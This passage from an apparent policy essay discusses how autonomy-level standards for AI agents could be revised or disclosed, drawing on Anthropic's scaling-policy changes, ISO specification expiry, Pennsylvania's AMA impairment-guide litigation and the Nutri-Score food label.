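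I think Anthropic changed the definitions mostly because it had learned more, and ended the pledge mostly because of competition. Its announcement in November is some evidence of good faith, because it said it had met the threshold even though it did not yet think any single model had. But by then the announcement had lighter consequences for Anthropic. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold leads to more monitoring, security research and outside review, but requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

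The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if an outside body could reject revisions. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose the board.

Anthropic could easily change its safety levels because few outsiders relied on them. Suppose an insurer had written "no ASL-3 models" into a contract in 2023. By the end of 2024, "ASL-3" would have meant a set of safeguards, and the clause would have seemed to forbid the use of stronger safeguards. A shared standard for agents needs a way to change without causing this problem for everyone who uses it.

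### Specifications that expire

ISO's Publicly Available Specification is a type of document meant to be temporary. A committee can approve one by simple majority, while a full International Standard needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, ISO's procedural rules, the specification lasts up to three years, and the committee may extend it once for up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another type of document or withdraw it.

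ISO and SAE published the 2021 driving levels in this form, as ISO/SAE PAS 22736, in August of that year, so its six years end in August 2027. The deadline may have helped to start the current revision, which began in August 2023, a year before the first term ran out. But SAE replaced its earlier editions sooner without a deadline, so the driving levels are weak evidence that an expiry date speeds up revision.

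An expiry date also does little to prevent lock-in if the documents that cite the specification stay in force. If ISO withdrew its version of the driving levels, SAE's own J3016 would remain, and so would California's permit rules, which cite J3016. To make a trial scale for agents temporary in practice, a legislature would also have to set an end date for the rule that uses it.

An expiry date would create some uncertainty for firms and users. An insurer that sold a three-year policy in the specification's fifth year could find that "level 4" had no official definition for the policy's last two years. It would probably protect itself by copying the old definition into the policy, which would keep the expired scale in use in private contracts. The committee could reduce this problem by announcing a replacement a year ahead and letting existing contracts run out under the old levels.

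### Citing one edition or the latest

When an American federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits it to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. Later revisions, including repairs to a bad category, don't apply until the agency adopts them.

Pennsylvania tried the opposite with a scale for injured workers. A 1996 law told doctors to rate each worker's permanent impairment as a percentage, using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). A worker rated below 50% could lose total-disability status and the right to payments beyond 500 weeks. The AMA was on its fourth edition when the law passed and its sixth when a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz at 10% in 2011. Some injuries rated above 50% under the fourth edition were rated below 50% under the sixth. The AMA had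 changed who could keep their benefits without a vote by the legislature.

In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down this part of the law because it gave a private body legislative power without adequate limits. Pennsylvania then had no valid way to make these ratings until October 2018, when lawmakers specified the April 2009 printing of the sixth edition and lowered the cutoff to 35%. Doctors there now know which book to use, but later AMA updates don't apply unless lawmakers adopt them.

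Courts don't all agree. New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a similar clause in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), partly because the AMA's guide had a purpose outside the law. Doctors would have used it even if no law had cited it. An autonomy scale that a few vendors wrote mainly for regulators to cite would have a weaker claim to the same treatment.

The conflict of interest would also be worse with agents. The AMA doesn't pay injured workers, whereas the companies on a standards committee may sell the agents it classifies. If a law cited the latest edition, those companies could change their own legal duties by moving an approval threshold. A dated citation with a scheduled review seems safer, because officials would have to examine each edition before it took effect. The European Commission does something similar when it checks a harmonised standard before listing it. The drawback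 is delay, during which a firm might have to satisfy the old edition for the regulator and the new one for its customers.

### Disclosing facts before assigning levels

A standards body could also start by standardizing only the facts needed to assign levels. For each agent, a developer would state which actions need approval, who gives it, who can interrupt the agent, and which tools it can use. This record would require no grading, whereas someone has to grade each dimension of Google DeepMind's agentic profile.

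The refund agent's record would list its $100 limit, the manager's role and the agent's access to the payment system. An insurer could infer from this that the agent is at level 4 on the user-role scale. If a committee later added a level for agents that never ask but accept interruptions, software could recalculate the levels of thousands of agents from their records, including those no longer running. Nobody can do that with an old form that lists only "level 4". Such records would lower the switching cost, which in the six-year example helped decide whether to adopt a scale at once.

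European food labels show how this can work. Since December 2016, EU law has required most packaged food to carry a table of its energy, fat, sugar, salt and other contents. In 2017 France introduced Nutri-Score, a voluntary label that turns such figures into a grade from A to E. The countries that use it later agreed on a stricter formula, and producers could calculate most of the new grades from figures they already had. But the formula also uses fibre and fruit content, which the compulsory table doesn't include, so producers had to supply those figures separately.

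Nutri-Score's new formula moved milk-based drinks into the same category as other drinks, which gave some drinkable yoghurts much worse grades. Danone responded in 2024 by removing the label from its drinkable yoghurts, which it could do because the label was voluntary. Recalculating the grades was easy, but a company that had advertised a good one still had a reason to resist. Shoppers lost the grade on products where it had worsened, though they could still read the compulsory nutrition table.

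AI companies have begun to disclose facts of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. The paper assigns no levels, so other companies could report the same measures without first agreeing on a scale. But the figures cover the whole company, and a clinic choosing an agent needs figures for one product.

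The value of disclosure also depends on what the company releases. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. When Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold, the public learned the result but not the forecasts behind it. An agent's approval settings are much less sensitive than its developer's research data, so an agent record should need fewer redactions, though a bank might not want to publish every tool its agent can access.

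The main drawback for buyers is the extra work. A small clinic would have to read a one-page record of facts instead of a single number, and two insurers might calculate different levels from the same record. Developers would face less uncertainty, because a statement that an agent asks before paying $500 stays true however a committee numbers the levels, but they would have to update the record whenever a setting changed. The committee also has to choose the right facts to record at the start. If the record doesn't include how many other agents share the same human approver, nobody can work that out years later for an agent that has been switched off.
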